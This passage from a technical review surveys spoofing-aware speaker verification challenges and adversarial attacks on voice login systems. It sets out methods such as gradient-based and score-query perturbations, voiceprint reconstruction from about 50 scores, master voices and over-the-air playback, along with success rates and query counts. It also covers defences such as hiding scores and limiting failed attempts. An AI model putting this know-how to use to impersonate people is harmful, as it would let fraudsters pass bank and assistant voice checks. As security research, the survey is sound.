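| Team T23 | open | 0.149 | 0.408 | 4.63% |
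| Team T36 | open | 0.120 | 0.429 | 4.54% |
| Team T39 | open | 0.116 | 0.458 | 4.32% |
| Team T45 | open | 0.076 | – | – |

The baseline with fused scores combined an ECAPA-TDNN with AASIST, the same designs as in the 2022 baselines, and was hardly better than having no detector. Fusion can still work well, as all the leading teams used separate verifiers and detectors, typically combining three to twelve detectors with one or two verifiers. Wang and colleagues infer that there was more to gain from improving the detectors.

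The choice of measure changes the ranking. T23 had the lowest t-DCF in the open condition but came sixth by a-DCF. The t-DCF measures each team's detector paired with the organisers' verifier, whereas the a-DCF also covers the team's own verifier and its way of combining the scores. T23 may therefore have had an excellent detector in a less successful system.

An a-DCF is harder to interpret than an error rate. T45's a-DCF of 0.281 in the closed condition could come from rejecting nearly 18% of customers or from accepting a third of the spoofs, with no other errors in either case. In the open condition, the corresponding limits are about 5% of customers and 9% of spoofs. The system presumably made some of both errors.

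### WildSpoof

The WildSpoof challenge set voice-cloning teams against verification teams. According to the *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025), the cloning teams built text-to-speech systems from real-world recordings, and the verification teams built verifiers protected against spoofing. The challenge used the same priors and costs as ASVspoof 5. Verification teams had to train on SpoofCeleb, a collection of real-world speech and fakes, but could also use pretrained models. The results appeared in December 2025, ahead of a 2026 conference.

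The organisers then tested the verifiers on the new clones and on existing datasets. *Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) lists the three best results. Its table appears to print the figures for T01 and T02 one column out of place. The version below corrects this, so the overall scores agree with the individual ones.

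| Test speech | T01 | T02 | T03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones from the text-to-speech teams | 0.086 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| SpoofCeleb | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.046 |
| ASVspoof 5 | 0.232 | 0.254 | 0.409 |
| "ASV 2022", apparently the SASV 2022 test | 0.035 | 0.167 | 0.325 |
| Overall a-DCF | 0.087 | 0.133 | 0.202 |

Wang, one of the organisers, reports in *Unification of speech deepfake detection and speaker privacy protection* that T01 led on three of the four sets, which also fits the corrected figures. Wang concludes that a test on one dataset can't measure how well a system generalizes.

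T03, the team of Farhadipour and colleagues, used a cascade of one detector and three verifiers. The detector had an EER of only 0.16% on SpoofCeleb's evaluation set, but the whole system's cost was about nine times as high on ASVspoof 5 as on SpoofCeleb. Even T01 had a cost of 0.232 on ASVspoof 5, three times that of the best open entry in the original contest. The trials may differ, and the original entrants also had that contest's training data.

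Separate models for spoofing detection and speaker verification remain common. In *DFKI-Speech System for WildSpoof Challenge*, Das, El Kheir and colleagues (2026) ran a detector and a verifier in tandem. In *BUT Systems for WildSpoof Challenge*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) fused the scores of their detectors and verifiers.

On the cloning side of the contest, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Yet Challenging to Detect* that their clones were the hardest for all three protected verifiers the organisers used to test them. The a-DCFs were 0.16, 0.26 and 0.52, so the same clones were a modest problem for one verifier and a severe one for another.

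### What a low cost can hide

All the a-DCFs in these tables are minimum costs, meaning the evaluators chose the threshold after seeing the correct answers. The ASVspoof 5 organisers didn't publish a-DCFs at a preset threshold for the verification track. Several of the leading detectors failed at a preset threshold, and it is unclear how many of the systems in the verification track would have failed too.

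The assumed shares of callers may also be far from a bank's actual ones. With 10,000 genuine calls a day, the contest's figures imply about 530 spoofed calls. Few banks can know how many they really get, because they don't notice the spoofs that succeed. A bank could calculate the cost for a range of plausible shares and check whether it would still prefer the same system.

Averaging over attacks can also hide one that usually succeeds. Suppose a test contains the same number of spoofs from each of 16 attacks, and a system accepts 1% of the spoofs from 15 of the attacks and 65% from the other. The average acceptance rate is 5%, as in the worked example, where the a-DCF was 0.12. For the strongest attack alone, the a-DCF is 0.63. An attacker who can find out which software works will use it, so a bank needs the acceptance rate for each attack as well as the overall a-DCF.

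SASV 2022 and ASVspoof 5 included no loudspeaker replays, so a system with a very low a-DCF on them might still accept a recording of the customer. *The Vietnamese Spoofing-aware Speaker Verification Challenge 2025* (Phuong, Hoang and Nguyen, 2025) describes a broader test that includes replayed and adversarial speech as well as cloned speech.

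## Adversarial perturbations that change who the verifier hears

A good voice clone sounds like the victim to both people and the verifier. An attacker can instead keep their own voice and add an adversarial perturbation, a faint noise calculated to move the recording's voiceprint towards the victim's. A listener still hears the attacker, perhaps on a slightly noisy line.

Let x be the attacker's recording, a list of samples between −1 and 1, and let e be the victim's voiceprint. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ such that

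score(e, x + δ) ≥ threshold, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample i

The limit ε keeps the change quiet. To get e, the attacker normally needs a recording of the victim, just as a cloner does.

### Following the gradient

An attacker with full access to the verifier can calculate the gradient g, which measures how fast the score would rise if each sample were increased slightly. The simplest attack moves every sample by ε in whichever direction raises the score. Kamel and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Kreuk and others in which this single step raised a neural verifier's false acceptance rate from 4.88% to 94.63%.

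Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps:

new x = clip(current x + α × sign(g))

The sign function keeps only whether each number in the gradient is positive or negative, so every sample moves up or down by the same small amount α. The clip function then pulls back any sample that has moved more than ε from its original value or left the range from −1 to 1. The software recalculates the gradient after each step because the best direction changes as the audio changes. It stops when the score reaches the threshold.

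Tiny changes are enough because there are so many of them. For small changes,

rise in score ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

If every sample moves by ε in its best direction, all the terms are positive and the sum is ε times the total size of the gradient. Four seconds of audio at 16,000 samples a second is 64,000 samples. With ε = 0.01 and a mean absolute gradient of 0.001 (an invented figure), the rise is

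64,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.64

Random noise of the same loudness would do almost nothing, because the positive and negative terms would mostly cancel. If every gradient were 0.001 in size, the typical change would be 0.01 × 0.001 × √64,000 ≈ 0.0025, about 250 times smaller than the change from an adversarial perturbation. This is why a verifier can work in a noisy kitchen and still be fooled by a much quieter perturbation.

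A rise of 0.64 is more than most attackers would need. In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked five recent verifiers whose EER thresholds are cosine similarities of about 0.33 to 0.39. The 0.64 figure is only a first approximation, since a cosine similarity can't exceed 1 and the gradient changes as the input changes.

### Attacking through a substitute model

Wang and colleagues' white-box attacks all succeeded. They also tested each perturbation in their AdvSV 2.0 dataset on the verifiers it wasn't made for. They used four-second clips of audiobook speech from 5,669 speakers, with an ε of 0.01 and at most 20 steps of 0.0005. The table shows attack success rates for the digital files.

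| Surrogate | RawNet3 as target | ECAPA-TDNN as target | ResNet as target | x-vector as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 100% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 23.0% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 72.0% | 100% | 49.1% | 78.2% |
| ResNet | 36.9% | 41.8% | 100% | 62.4% |
| x-vector | 51.1% | 56.7% | 45.1% | 100% |
| The three other than the target | 88.9% | 70.3% | 66.7% | 88.2% |

For the last row, the software adjusted the perturbation against each surrogate in turn and stopped when all three accepted the recording. A perturbation that fools three different networks is less likely to depend on a quirk of one. For every target, using all three surrogates outperformed the best single surrogate by 10 to 18 percentage points.

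Perturbations can also transfer better in one direction than the other. Those made on ECAPA-TDNN fooled RawNet3 72% of the time, but those made on RawNet3 fooled ECAPA-TDNN only 14.3% of the time. RawNet3 learns its features from the raw waveform, while the other three networks start from the same hand-designed features. The RawNet3 perturbations may therefore rely on details that those features discard.

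A real attacker might succeed less often than these figures suggest, because all four networks were trained on VoxCeleb2 and the attack algorithm used the victim's enrolment recording. However, the algorithm might have succeeded more often if it had not stopped as soon as the surrogates accepted the speech, which left no margin for differences between models.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

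An attacker who can't see inside the verifier may still see its scores. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, showed how to use them with an attack called FakeBob. At each step, FakeBob submits 50 copies of the current recording with slight random noise, arranged in opposite pairs. If one copy adds the noise pattern u, scaled down by a small number σ, and its partner subtracts it, then

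score(x + σu) − score(x − σu) ≈ 2σ × (g · u)

If adding a noise pattern u to the recording gives a higher score than subtracting it, moving in the direction of u raises the score. FakeBob weights 50 noise patterns (25 directions and their opposites) by their scores and averages them to get a rough estimate of the gradient, then takes a step as in projected gradient descent. Twenty-five directions are very few for a recording with tens of thousands of samples, but the steps only need to raise the score on average.

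FakeBob has to estimate the system's acceptance threshold. It sets a target slightly above the current score, reaches it, and repeats this until the system accepts the audio. In tests on an i-vector system with thresholds between 1.45 and 1.84, the estimates were at most 0.03 too high.

FakeBob succeeded 99% of the time against two older types of verifier, averaging about 4,200 queries against the i-vector system and 1,950 against a Gaussian mixture model. Against the i-vector system, it needed about 1,550 queries when the attacker and victim were of the same sex and 6,750 when they weren't. The thresholds were lenient enough that about one in ten ordinary impostors also passed. But FakeBob also succeeded every time against a commercial Chinese system with error rates of only 0.15%, after an average of 2,500 queries.

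Hwang and colleagues say FakeBob needs 10,000 queries or more. In their own tests on five recent networks, a similar search with no limit on loudness took an average of 6,300 queries at the EER threshold and 13,600 at a stricter threshold that minimizes a detection cost with NIST's weights.

### Fifty scores and no recording of the victim

Hwang and colleagues searched by varying the 512 numbers that set the voice in YourTTS, a zero-shot voice cloning system, rather than the 48,000 numbers in three seconds of audio. Most changes to those 48,000 numbers don't produce anything like another person's voice.

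YourTTS already turns a voiceprint into speech, but the speech does not match the voiceprint very closely. The team synthesized speech from the voiceprints of VoxCeleb1 recordings and compared the voiceprints of the results with the originals. Their similarity averaged 0.40, compared with 0.65 for two genuine recordings of one person and 0.14 for recordings of different people. The team then retrained YourTTS, always with the same sentence, so that the voiceprint of its output matched the input voiceprint. A second training rule preserved the similarities between different speakers, which helped the attack work against unfamiliar verifiers.

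One version of the attack runs FakeBob's type of search on the 512 numbers. A faster version uses 50 recordings of other voices, which the attacker chooses in advance so that their voiceprints v₁ to v₅₀, according to the attacker's own verifier, are nearly at right angles to one another. The attacker submits all 50 under the victim's name and notes the scores. If the two verifiers judge similarity in much the same way, each score is approximately

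sᵢ ≈ vᵢ · e

For exactly perpendicular voiceprints of length 1, the natural estimate of the victim's voiceprint is

estimate of e = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s₅₀v₅₀

The retrained YourTTS turns this estimate into speech. The attacker never needs a recording of the victim.

| Target verifier | Success with 50 queries, EER threshold | Success with 50 queries, stricter threshold | Average queries for the adaptive search (EER / stricter threshold) |
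|---|---|---|---|
| ReDimNet, small | 91.7% | 59.8% | 200 / 500 |
| ReDimNet, medium | 85.5% | 44.3% | 300 / 600 |
| ResNet34 with attention | 76.2% | 34.5% | 400 / 900 |
| ResNet100 with attention | 62.2% | 19.9% | 500 / 1,000 |
| TitaNet | 68.5% | 17.0% | 300 / 800 |

The adaptive search succeeded for all 100 target recordings tried on each verifier, at both thresholds. The faster attack averaged 77% at the EER threshold and 35% at the stricter one. The paper's headline figure of 91.65% is the best of that attack's five results.

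Geometry suggests why the threshold matters so much. Fifty scores are too few to determine the 512 numbers in a voiceprint. If voiceprints were spread evenly in all directions, an estimate from 50 perpendicular ones would have a similarity to the true voiceprint of about √(50/512) ≈ 0.31, just short of the EER thresholds. Real voiceprints probably cluster in fewer directions, so the estimate is often close enough to pass at those thresholds. The stricter thresholds require similarities of 0.45 to 0.51, which are much harder to reach.

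This attack produces synthetic speech with no original recording to stay close to, so it isn't strictly a perturbation. A spoofing detector might catch the output. Hwang and colleagues tested only openly available verifiers, after they asked to test commercial services and did not get permission.

### Why the score should stay hidden

An app may reveal more about a login attempt than a phone call to a bank, where the caller hears only whether the login worked. Hwang and colleagues point out that cloud services often return a similarity score so that each business can choose its own threshold. The score can reach the customer's device even if the screen shows only "accepted" or "rejected". If the verifier runs on a phone the attacker controls, the attacker can read the score from memory.

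Without scores, an attacker learns very little from a failed attempt, because a near miss and a hopeless one get the same answer. Hwang and colleagues list one attack, Occam, that works from decisions alone, but it needs 10,000 queries or more. Blocking an account after a few failures makes Occam impractical and would also stop the 50-query attack.

Rounding the scores would give only partial protection. In the invented example with gradients of 0.001, the two scores in a pair typically differ by about 0.0005 at the noise level FakeBob used, and rounding to two decimal places would usually hide that difference. The 50-query attack uses the scores themselves rather than tiny differences between them, so rounding would probably weaken it much less.

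Hiding scores doesn't prevent transfer attacks. Chen and colleagues had to rely on transfer against Microsoft Azure because it returned only decisions and broad confidence levels. They sent 200 perturbed recordings to its fixed-phrase verifier, which returned an error message about noise for 190 and accepted only one. QFA2SR, a 2023 attack, did much better. It combines several surrogates and makes no queries to the target while preparing the audio, and Kamel and colleagues report success rates of up to 89.3% against commercial services.

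### One sound for many recordings or many victims

An ordinary perturbation fits one finished recording, so it is of little use if the bank prompts for new words. A universal perturbation is a single δ that works with many recordings. The attacker computes it by

maximizing the average of score(e, x + δ) over many recordings x

and can then add it to whatever they say. TimbreAdv, a universal attack from 2025 that Kamel and colleagues review, succeeded 95.1% of the time as a digital signal and didn't have to be synchronized with the speech. Another 2025 attack, by Sankala and others, targeted verifiers that expect a fixed passphrase. One perturbation got speakers accepted with the wrong phrase more than half the time, without using the victim's enrolment recording.

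A master voice is a single recording that matches many enrolled people. Where the mimicry researchers' "wolf" is born with a voice like many others, an attacker can construct a master voice by optimization. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) defines it as the recording w that achieves

the maximum, over all recordings w, of the share of users whose verifier accepts w

The attacker doesn't need to know these users or have their recordings, as long as the voices used for the optimization resemble theirs.

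The paper also defines a sequence of master voices for services that allow several attempts. The attacker chooses the recordings to maximize the share of users who match at least one of them. Suppose two recordings each match 10% of users. Together they cover 20% if they match different users, but only 10% if they match the same ones. The attacker therefore does better by designing each new recording for users the earlier ones missed.

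Limits on failed attempts protect less against this attack than against score queries, because the attacker can try one recording once on each of many accounts. To detect it, a bank would have to notice the same audio or the same caller across accounts. The attacker would still need whatever account details the bank asks for before the voice check.

### Can anyone hear it?

The limit ε says how far any one sample can move, but not how loud the perturbation is compared with the speech. For that, researchers use the signal-to-noise ratio:

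SNR in decibels = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the perturbation)

FakeBob's digital attacks used an ε of 0.002 and had an SNR of about 31 dB, so the speech had over 1,000 times the power of the perturbation. Raising ε fivefold to 0.01, the limit in AdvSV 2.0, would lower the SNR by 14 dB if the perturbation used the full limit. Wang and colleagues call their perturbations imperceptible but don't report a listening test.

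Whether listeners notice a perturbation depends on more than its loudness, because they miss a quiet sound that is close in time and frequency to a loud one. VMask, an attack from 2020, uses this effect to hide its perturbation under the speech. According to Kamel and colleagues, it raised a false acceptance rate from 3.9% to 88.2%.

Chen and colleagues asked 108 people whether recordings were clean or noisy. On average, 10.7% heard noise in the originals, 20.2% in weakly perturbed versions, and 84.8% in versions perturbed strongly enough for the attack to survive playback through a loudspeaker. Another 161 people judged whether two recordings came from the same speaker. They answered "same" for 54.6% of pairs in which one recording was perturbed, and for 53.7% of unperturbed pairs from one speaker. The perturbation apparently didn't disguise the attacker's voice, but this evidence is weak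 because listeners recognized unperturbed matches only about half the time.

An automated login may have no human listener, in which case the perturbation can be audible. Keeping it quiet matters more when a bank agent is on the line or when the service rejects noisy audio, as Azure did.

How far an adversarial perturbation shifts a voiceprint may depend on the speech sounds involved. In *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (2025), Dar, Yan and colleagues perturbed recordings of 109 speakers so that DeepSpeech, a speech recognizer, would output 16 chosen phrases. They then measured how far the voiceprints had drifted from the originals. They conclude that fricatives (such as "s" and "sh"), affricates (such as "ch") and the contrast between voiced and unvoiced stops (such as "b" and "p") were especially unstable, while vowel-rich phrases were resilient.

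In their figures, the link between longer targets and fewer matches is clearer. At a threshold that admits 0.1% of impostors, ECAPA-TDNN still matched every speaker when the target was "yes" or "open the door", but only 44% when it was a very long sentence containing every letter of the alphabet. It matched 99% for a short phrase full of "s" and "sh" sounds and 100% for a string of voiced stops. Some of the longest targets also had much louder perturbations, so the effects of length, loudness and speech sounds are hard to separate.

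The study also has limited bearing on voice login. Dar and colleagues classified the sounds in the phrases they wanted DeepSpeech to transcribe, not the sounds in the recordings they perturbed. The voiceprints drifted away from the speaker's as a side effect, whereas an impostor needs to move their own voiceprint towards a particular victim's.

### Why perturb a clone?

An attacker can clone a victim's voice without knowing anything about the verifier. One reason to add a perturbation as well is that some clones narrowly fail. In the invented example, the score rises by about 64 × ε. Raising a stranger's recording from 0 to a threshold of 0.4 would take an ε of about 0.006, while raising a clone from 0.3 would take 0.0016, which is 12 dB quieter. Malacopula, one of the adversarial filters in ASVspoof 5, similarly reshapes cloned speech to match the victim's voiceprint more closely, and one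 filter can serve many recordings.

Kamel and colleagues say the main reason to add an adversarial perturbation to a voice clone is to evade the spoofing detector. The clone supplies the victim's voice, and the perturbation hides the signs of synthesis. They consider this the most threatening combination in practice, and cite attacks optimized to fool the verifier and the detector together. But they note that nobody has established whether each part makes the other more effective or their effects just add up.

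## Adversarial perturbations played through a loudspeaker

Most published success rates for perturbations were measured on digital files. An attacker who holds a loudspeaker to a phone, or plays sound to a voice assistant across a room, needs a perturbation that still works after playback distorts it.

### What playback changes

Suppose a loudspeaker plays a single click. The microphone records a sharp peak for the direct sound and then smaller ones for the echoes, all slightly smeared by the equipment. This recording is the impulse response, h. Any digital sound is a series of clicks of different sizes, one per sample, so the microphone records the sum of many scaled and delayed copies of h. Engineers call this operation convolution (∗ below):

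recorded sound = h ∗ (x + δ) + n

As before, x is the attacker's recording and δ is the perturbation; n is the noise at the microphone. Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019), in *Imperio*, modelled playback as a convolution for attacks on speech recognition. *AS2T* (2022) did the same for speaker recognition and treated distortion from the uneven response of the loudspeaker and microphone separately from the room's echoes. The formula is the earlier replay equation in another form, because convolving two signals in time is equivalent to multiplying their spectra.

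An echo that travels 34 cm further than the direct sound arrives about a millisecond late. At 1,000 Hz that delay is one whole cycle, so the echo strengthens the direct sound. At 500 and 1,500 Hz the echo arrives half a cycle out of step and weakens it. Moving the phone a few centimetres changes which frequencies the echo strengthens and which it weakens.

Verifiers learn in training to ignore echo, but an ordinary perturbation has no such preparation. After playback, the rise in the score is roughly

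g₁(h ∗ δ)₁ + g₂(h ∗ δ)₂ + … + gₙ(h ∗ δ)ₙ

and some of the terms, which were all positive in the digital file, may now be negative. If playback scrambled the signs completely, the rise in the invented example would fall from 0.64 to about 0.0025, no better than random noise. Real rooms scramble them only partly.

Background noise can also weaken a perturbation. Verifiers usually work with the logarithm of the energy in each band, and noise fills the quiet moments and bands where a small change would have had the most effect. The loudspeaker's distortion, which a convolution can't represent, weakens the perturbation further.

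### Preparing a perturbation for many rooms

The usual remedy is to include playback in the calculation. The attacker collects or simulates many impulse responses and looks for the perturbation that

maximizes the average of score(e, h ∗ (x + δ) + n) over many h and n

with the same limit ε on each sample. At every step, the software passes the audio through one or more simulated channels, scores the results and works backwards. A sample of the played sound affects the recorded sample at that moment and, through the echoes, many later ones. If g is the gradient at the microphone, the gradient at the loudspeaker is therefore

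gradient for sample t = h₀gₜ + h₁gₜ₊₁ + h₂gₜ₊₂ + …

Averaging over channels favours changes that help in most of them. These changes are usually less efficient than those made for a single digital file, so the perturbation has to be louder.

*Practical adversarial attacks against speaker recognition systems* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack that included an estimated impulse response. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when supplied as a digital file and 50% of the time when played over the air.

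Xie, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time, Universal, and Robust Adversarial Attacks Against Speaker Recognition Systems*, measured how much it helps to account for room acoustics when computing a perturbation. They attacked an x-vector system that chose among 109 enrolled speakers. Their universal perturbation was a one-second noise, repeated for the length of the speech. They simulated a room of 5 × 5 × 3 metres, used 100 placements of loudspeaker and microphone to compute the perturbation, and tested it on 20 others. A perturbation computed without room impulse responses succeeded 1.33% of the time, hardly more than the 0.9% expected from picking a speaker at random. An equally loud perturbation computed with them succeeded 90.19% of the time, and a much quieter version succeeded 78.25% of the time.

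Those 20 test placements were in the same simulated room, and nobody played anything through a real loudspeaker. The attack also depends on knowing the network. *DUAP* (2026) reports that a universal attack by Xie and colleagues, apparently this one, worked well on ECAPA-TDNN, but its success rate fell below 5% when the same perturbation was used against models built on WavLM and HuBERT.

Optimizing an attack for more simulated rooms doesn't necessarily improve it. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (2026) describes an attack optimized for over 700 simulated rooms. But *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), also on speech recognition, found little difference between using impulse responses from one room and from 32 or 128. The positions of the loudspeaker and the listener may matter more than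 the room, which fits the single-echo example.

An attacker calling a bank's phone line faces less uncertainty than one targeting a smart speaker in a stranger's kitchen, because the caller chooses the room, the loudspeaker and the handset, and can measure h in advance. The telephone network is the only part the caller cannot control.

### Talking while the perturbation plays

The attacks described so far combine the speech and the perturbation in one audio file. This keeps the two synchronized, so starting the file late makes little difference. But the loudspeaker then plays the voice as well, which adds many signs of playback that a replay detector can pick up.

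An attacker can instead speak live while a loudspeaker plays only the perturbation. The microphone then records

recorded sound = h₁ ∗ voice + h₂ ∗ δ + n

where h₁ describes the path from the mouth and h₂ the path through the loudspeaker. The voice and the perturbation now have different echoes, and their relative timing is uncertain. At 2,000 Hz, a shift of a quarter of a millisecond, or about 9 cm of travel, turns a peak into a trough. The attacker therefore needs a universal perturbation that also works with many delays.

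The perturbation's loudness at the microphone also depends on how far away the loudspeaker is. Ignoring echoes, halving that distance raises the level at the microphone by 6 dB without turning up the loudspeaker. Xie and colleagues proposed playing their noise beside a talking person, but they simulated both sounds travelling along the same path.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations*, tested the idea with people. The system they attacked prompted for a text, then checked the speaker's identity, the words and signs of replay. They computed a universal perturbation with full access to the verifier, then reduced its spectrum as far as they could while keeping the attack effective, so that a speech recognizer would still recognize the words.

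For the physical test, the researchers measured the impulse response of a meeting room. Volunteers then spoke 1.7 metres from a microphone while a nearby laptop played the perturbation. When one man posed as another, every attempt fooled the verifier. The speech recognizer's word error rate rose from 11.42% to 14.97%. Random noise with the same peak level never fooled the verifier, and it disturbed the recognizer more than the perturbation did.

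That perfect score appears to come from only about 30 recordings, 15 sentences for each of two pairings, made in a room that the attackers had measured. The replay detector also caught about a third of the live attacks. It let 67.7% of them pass, compared with 37.7% of 45 finished files from earlier attacks. According to the paper, this detector won the 2019 replay contest, and the winning entry had an EER above 30% on real replays. Speaking live probably removes some signs of replay, but a better detector might catch more of these attacks.

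A universal perturbation has to suit every speech sound, which wastes some of its energy. *Push the Limit of Adversarial Example Attack on Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes PhyTalker, which instead uses 40 perturbations for different speech sounds and plays the appropriate one as the attacker talks. Its average success rate was 85.5%. The timing has to be much tighter than for a repeated noise because many speech sounds last less than a tenth of a second.

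### Speaking through a tube

An attacker can also change the spectrum of live speech without any electronics. In *Tubes Among Us* (2023), Ahmed, Wani and colleagues found that people who spoke through a tube could make speaker identification models mistake them for other people. A tube that is open at both ends strengthens frequencies near

n × c / 2L, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

where c is the speed of sound and L is the tube's length. A half-metre tube has resonances about 340 Hz apart. The tube gives the speaker an extra resonator of whatever size they like.

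The attacker can adjust little more than the tube's length and width, compared with tens of thousands of samples in a digital perturbation, so it is hard to impersonate a particular person. The attack better suits someone who can test tubes on a copy of the model, see whose voice each one imitates, and choose a victim from those matches. Identification is also easier to fool than verification, because the wrong speaker only needs a higher score than the other speakers. However, the attack uses no loudspeaker, so a detector that looks for signs of playback equipment will not find any.

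### Playing to an unfamiliar system

*QFA2SR* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a query-free transfer attack that also simulates playback. The attacker needs some of the victim's speech, but not the enrolment recordings or a recording of the victim saying the passphrase. An impostor records the passphrase, and the software perturbs that recording.

The attack software rescales each surrogate's losses as it runs, because surrogates with much larger losses would otherwise dominate. It also randomly distorts the audio at every step. Some distortions, such as echo and noise, imitate playback. Others change the speed or delete brief moments and narrow frequency bands.

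These distortions helped even without a loudspeaker. They raised the success rate of digital files sent to Microsoft Azure's speaker identification service from 42.8% to 89.6%. A perturbation that still works after random distortion probably depends less on the particular features of one network. But the same distortions reduced FakeBob's success on Azure from 17.5% to 3.8%. Random distortion can easily mask the small score differences that FakeBob relies on.

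For the over-the-air tests, the team recruited six volunteers and placed a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from each voice assistant, in a meeting room with a noisy air conditioner. The attack succeeded 60% of the time against Google Assistant, 46% against Apple's Siri and 70% against Alibaba's TMall Genie. The team used a different loudspeaker for each assistant, so these rates don't show which has the best verifier. The team reported the weaknesses to all the companies, and the services may have changed since.

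In the digital tests, the perturbations were much louder relative to the speech than FakeBob's, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 11 to 12 dB compared with about 31 dB. In a listening test with 126 people, listeners judged in 76.7% of answers that a perturbed recording and the victim's real speech came from different people. The test didn't measure whether the recordings sounded noisy.

Playback also made the perturbed recordings easier to detect. Void, a spoofing detector trained on ASVspoof replay data, flagged 80.2% of them after playback but only 11.0% of the digital versions. It also flagged 20.9% of genuine speech, a false alarm rate far too high for a bank.

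### Nine pairs of devices

AdvSV 2.0 has the largest set of over-the-air results for speaker verifiers (the previous section covers its digital results). Wang and colleagues played the perturbed files through three loudspeakers, which cost about $300, $90 and $50, and recorded them on an iPhone (about $900) and two Android phones (about $750 and $310). They recorded in a soundproof studio, with the microphone always 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker at an angle of 90 degrees. Including the digital files, the dataset has almost 630,000 recordings.

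Subtracting the average losses that Wang and colleagues report from the digital success rates gives these results over the air:

| Surrogate | RawNet3 as target | ECAPA-TDNN as target | ResNet as target | x-vector as target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet3 | 33.5% | 10.8% | 9.0% | 16.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 59.4% | 100% | 45.1% | 65.7% |
| ResNet | 28.9% | 34.3% | 100% | 50.0% |
| x-vector | 43.3% | 47.5% | 41.9% | 100% |
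| The three other than the target | 79.5% | 57.8% | 60.3% | 75.8% |

Playback did not lower the success rate of white-box attacks on three of the four verifiers, but on RawNet3 the rate fell from 100% to 33.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this drop to RawNet3's learned front end. The other networks use hand-designed features called mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarize the energy in broad frequency bands spaced roughly as human hearing is. Playback disturbs these summaries less than it disturbs the fine detail of a waveform.

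But the table suggests that perturbations made on RawNet3 are fragile, rather than that RawNet3 is hard to fool. Perturbations made on ECAPA-TDNN fooled RawNet3 59.4% of the time after playback, and those made on all three other networks did so 79.5% of the time. Even an attacker with full access to RawNet3 would have had more success using the other three networks instead. A perturbation has to alter the energy in a whole band to change an MFCC, and a change of that type is more likely to survive a loudspeaker. The gradient of a network that reads the waveform, as RawNet3 does, can lead to much finer patterns.

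Surprisingly, the attacks on the three MFCC verifiers were no less successful through a loudspeaker, even though the search stopped as soon as the digital file passed. The last step of the search may often have pushed the score well past the threshold, but Wang and colleagues don't report the scores.

More expensive equipment didn't make the attack more reliable. For the white-box attack on RawNet3, the average success rate was 30.6% with the most expensive loudspeaker, 38.6% with the middle one and 31.4% with the cheapest. The choice of phone made more difference, with averages of 40.5% for the iPhone, 34.1% for the cheaper Android phone and 25.9% for the more expensive one. There was only one device at each price, so these differences could come from the particular devices rather than their prices.

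### A network that imitates playback

Wang and colleagues also trained a network, which they call a neural replay simulator, on 9,000 pairs of clean and replayed recordings. It predicts how a clean recording would sound after a given loudspeaker had played it and a given phone had recorded it. Unlike a convolution, such a network can also imitate a loudspeaker's distortion.

The team used the simulator in attacks on RawNet3 and ECAPA-TDNN. The ranges in the table cover the nine pairs of devices.

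| Attack | Digital file, no simulator | Over the air, no simulator | Over the air, with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box on RawNet3 | 100% | 33.5% (21.6–48.3%) | 66.9% (40.4–83.8%) |
| Three other networks, to RawNet3 | 88.9% | 79.5% (70.9–84.7%) | 80.8% (66.0–91.6%) |
| White-box on ECAPA-TDNN | 100% | 100% (99.9–100%) | 100% |
| Three other networks, to ECAPA-TDNN | 70.3% | 57.8% (54.9–60.6%) | 75.8% (68.7–86.9%) |

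According to the paper, the simulator lets the search optimize a perturbation for playback conditions. However, the printed algorithm computes every gradient on the verifier alone. It uses the simulator only to create its starting point, a simulated replay of the clean speech, and to check after each step whether a replay of the result would pass, in which case it stops. The starting point probably has little lasting effect, because the first step pulls every sample back to within ε of the original recording.

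If the team's code matches the printed algorithm, the gain may come mainly from searching for longer. The ordinary attack stops when the digital file barely passes, while the new one continues until the file passes by enough to survive a simulated replay. The transfer results support this explanation. With the simulator, the attack on ECAPA-TDNN succeeded more often after playback (75.8%) than the ordinary attack did as a digital file (70.3%), so the simulator did more than offset the loss from playback. The paper doesn't test an ordinary attack with the same number of steps, which would have been a useful comparison.

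An earlier study, *An Initial Investigation of Neural Replay Simulator for Over-the-Air Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), did use the simulator to choose the direction of each step, passing the gradient back through both the simulator and the verifier. A second version of the attack alternates between going through the simulator and attacking the verifier directly, until both the simulated replay and the digital file pass. The study reports considerably higher success over the air, also in a soundproof studio, with one phone playing the files and another recording them from half a metre away.

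### Outside the studio

A soundproof studio keeps out noise and probably has little echo. At 0.3 metres, the direct sound is also much stronger than any echo. At 1.5 metres, the distance in the QFA2SR tests, the direct sound is about 14 dB weaker, while the echoes in an ordinary room hardly change. AdvSV 2.0 is therefore good evidence about loudspeakers and phones held close together, but weak evidence about attacks from across a room.

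The best indication of how much the room matters comes from speech recognition. In *Room for Error*, Cullen, Marchant and colleagues (2026) ran over 8 million simulated attacks on the recognizers Whisper and wav2vec. Taking the acoustics into account raised the word error rate by up to 94.5% in relative terms. A result from one position in one room could therefore overstate or understate how well an attack would work in another, since echo and noise weaken an attack that doesn't account for them, but an attacker who plans for the room can recover much of the loss.

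These figures don't apply directly to voice login. An attack that only has to garble a transcript can succeed in many ways, but an impostor has to produce a voiceprint close to one particular person's. No comparable simulation seems to exist for speaker verifiers.

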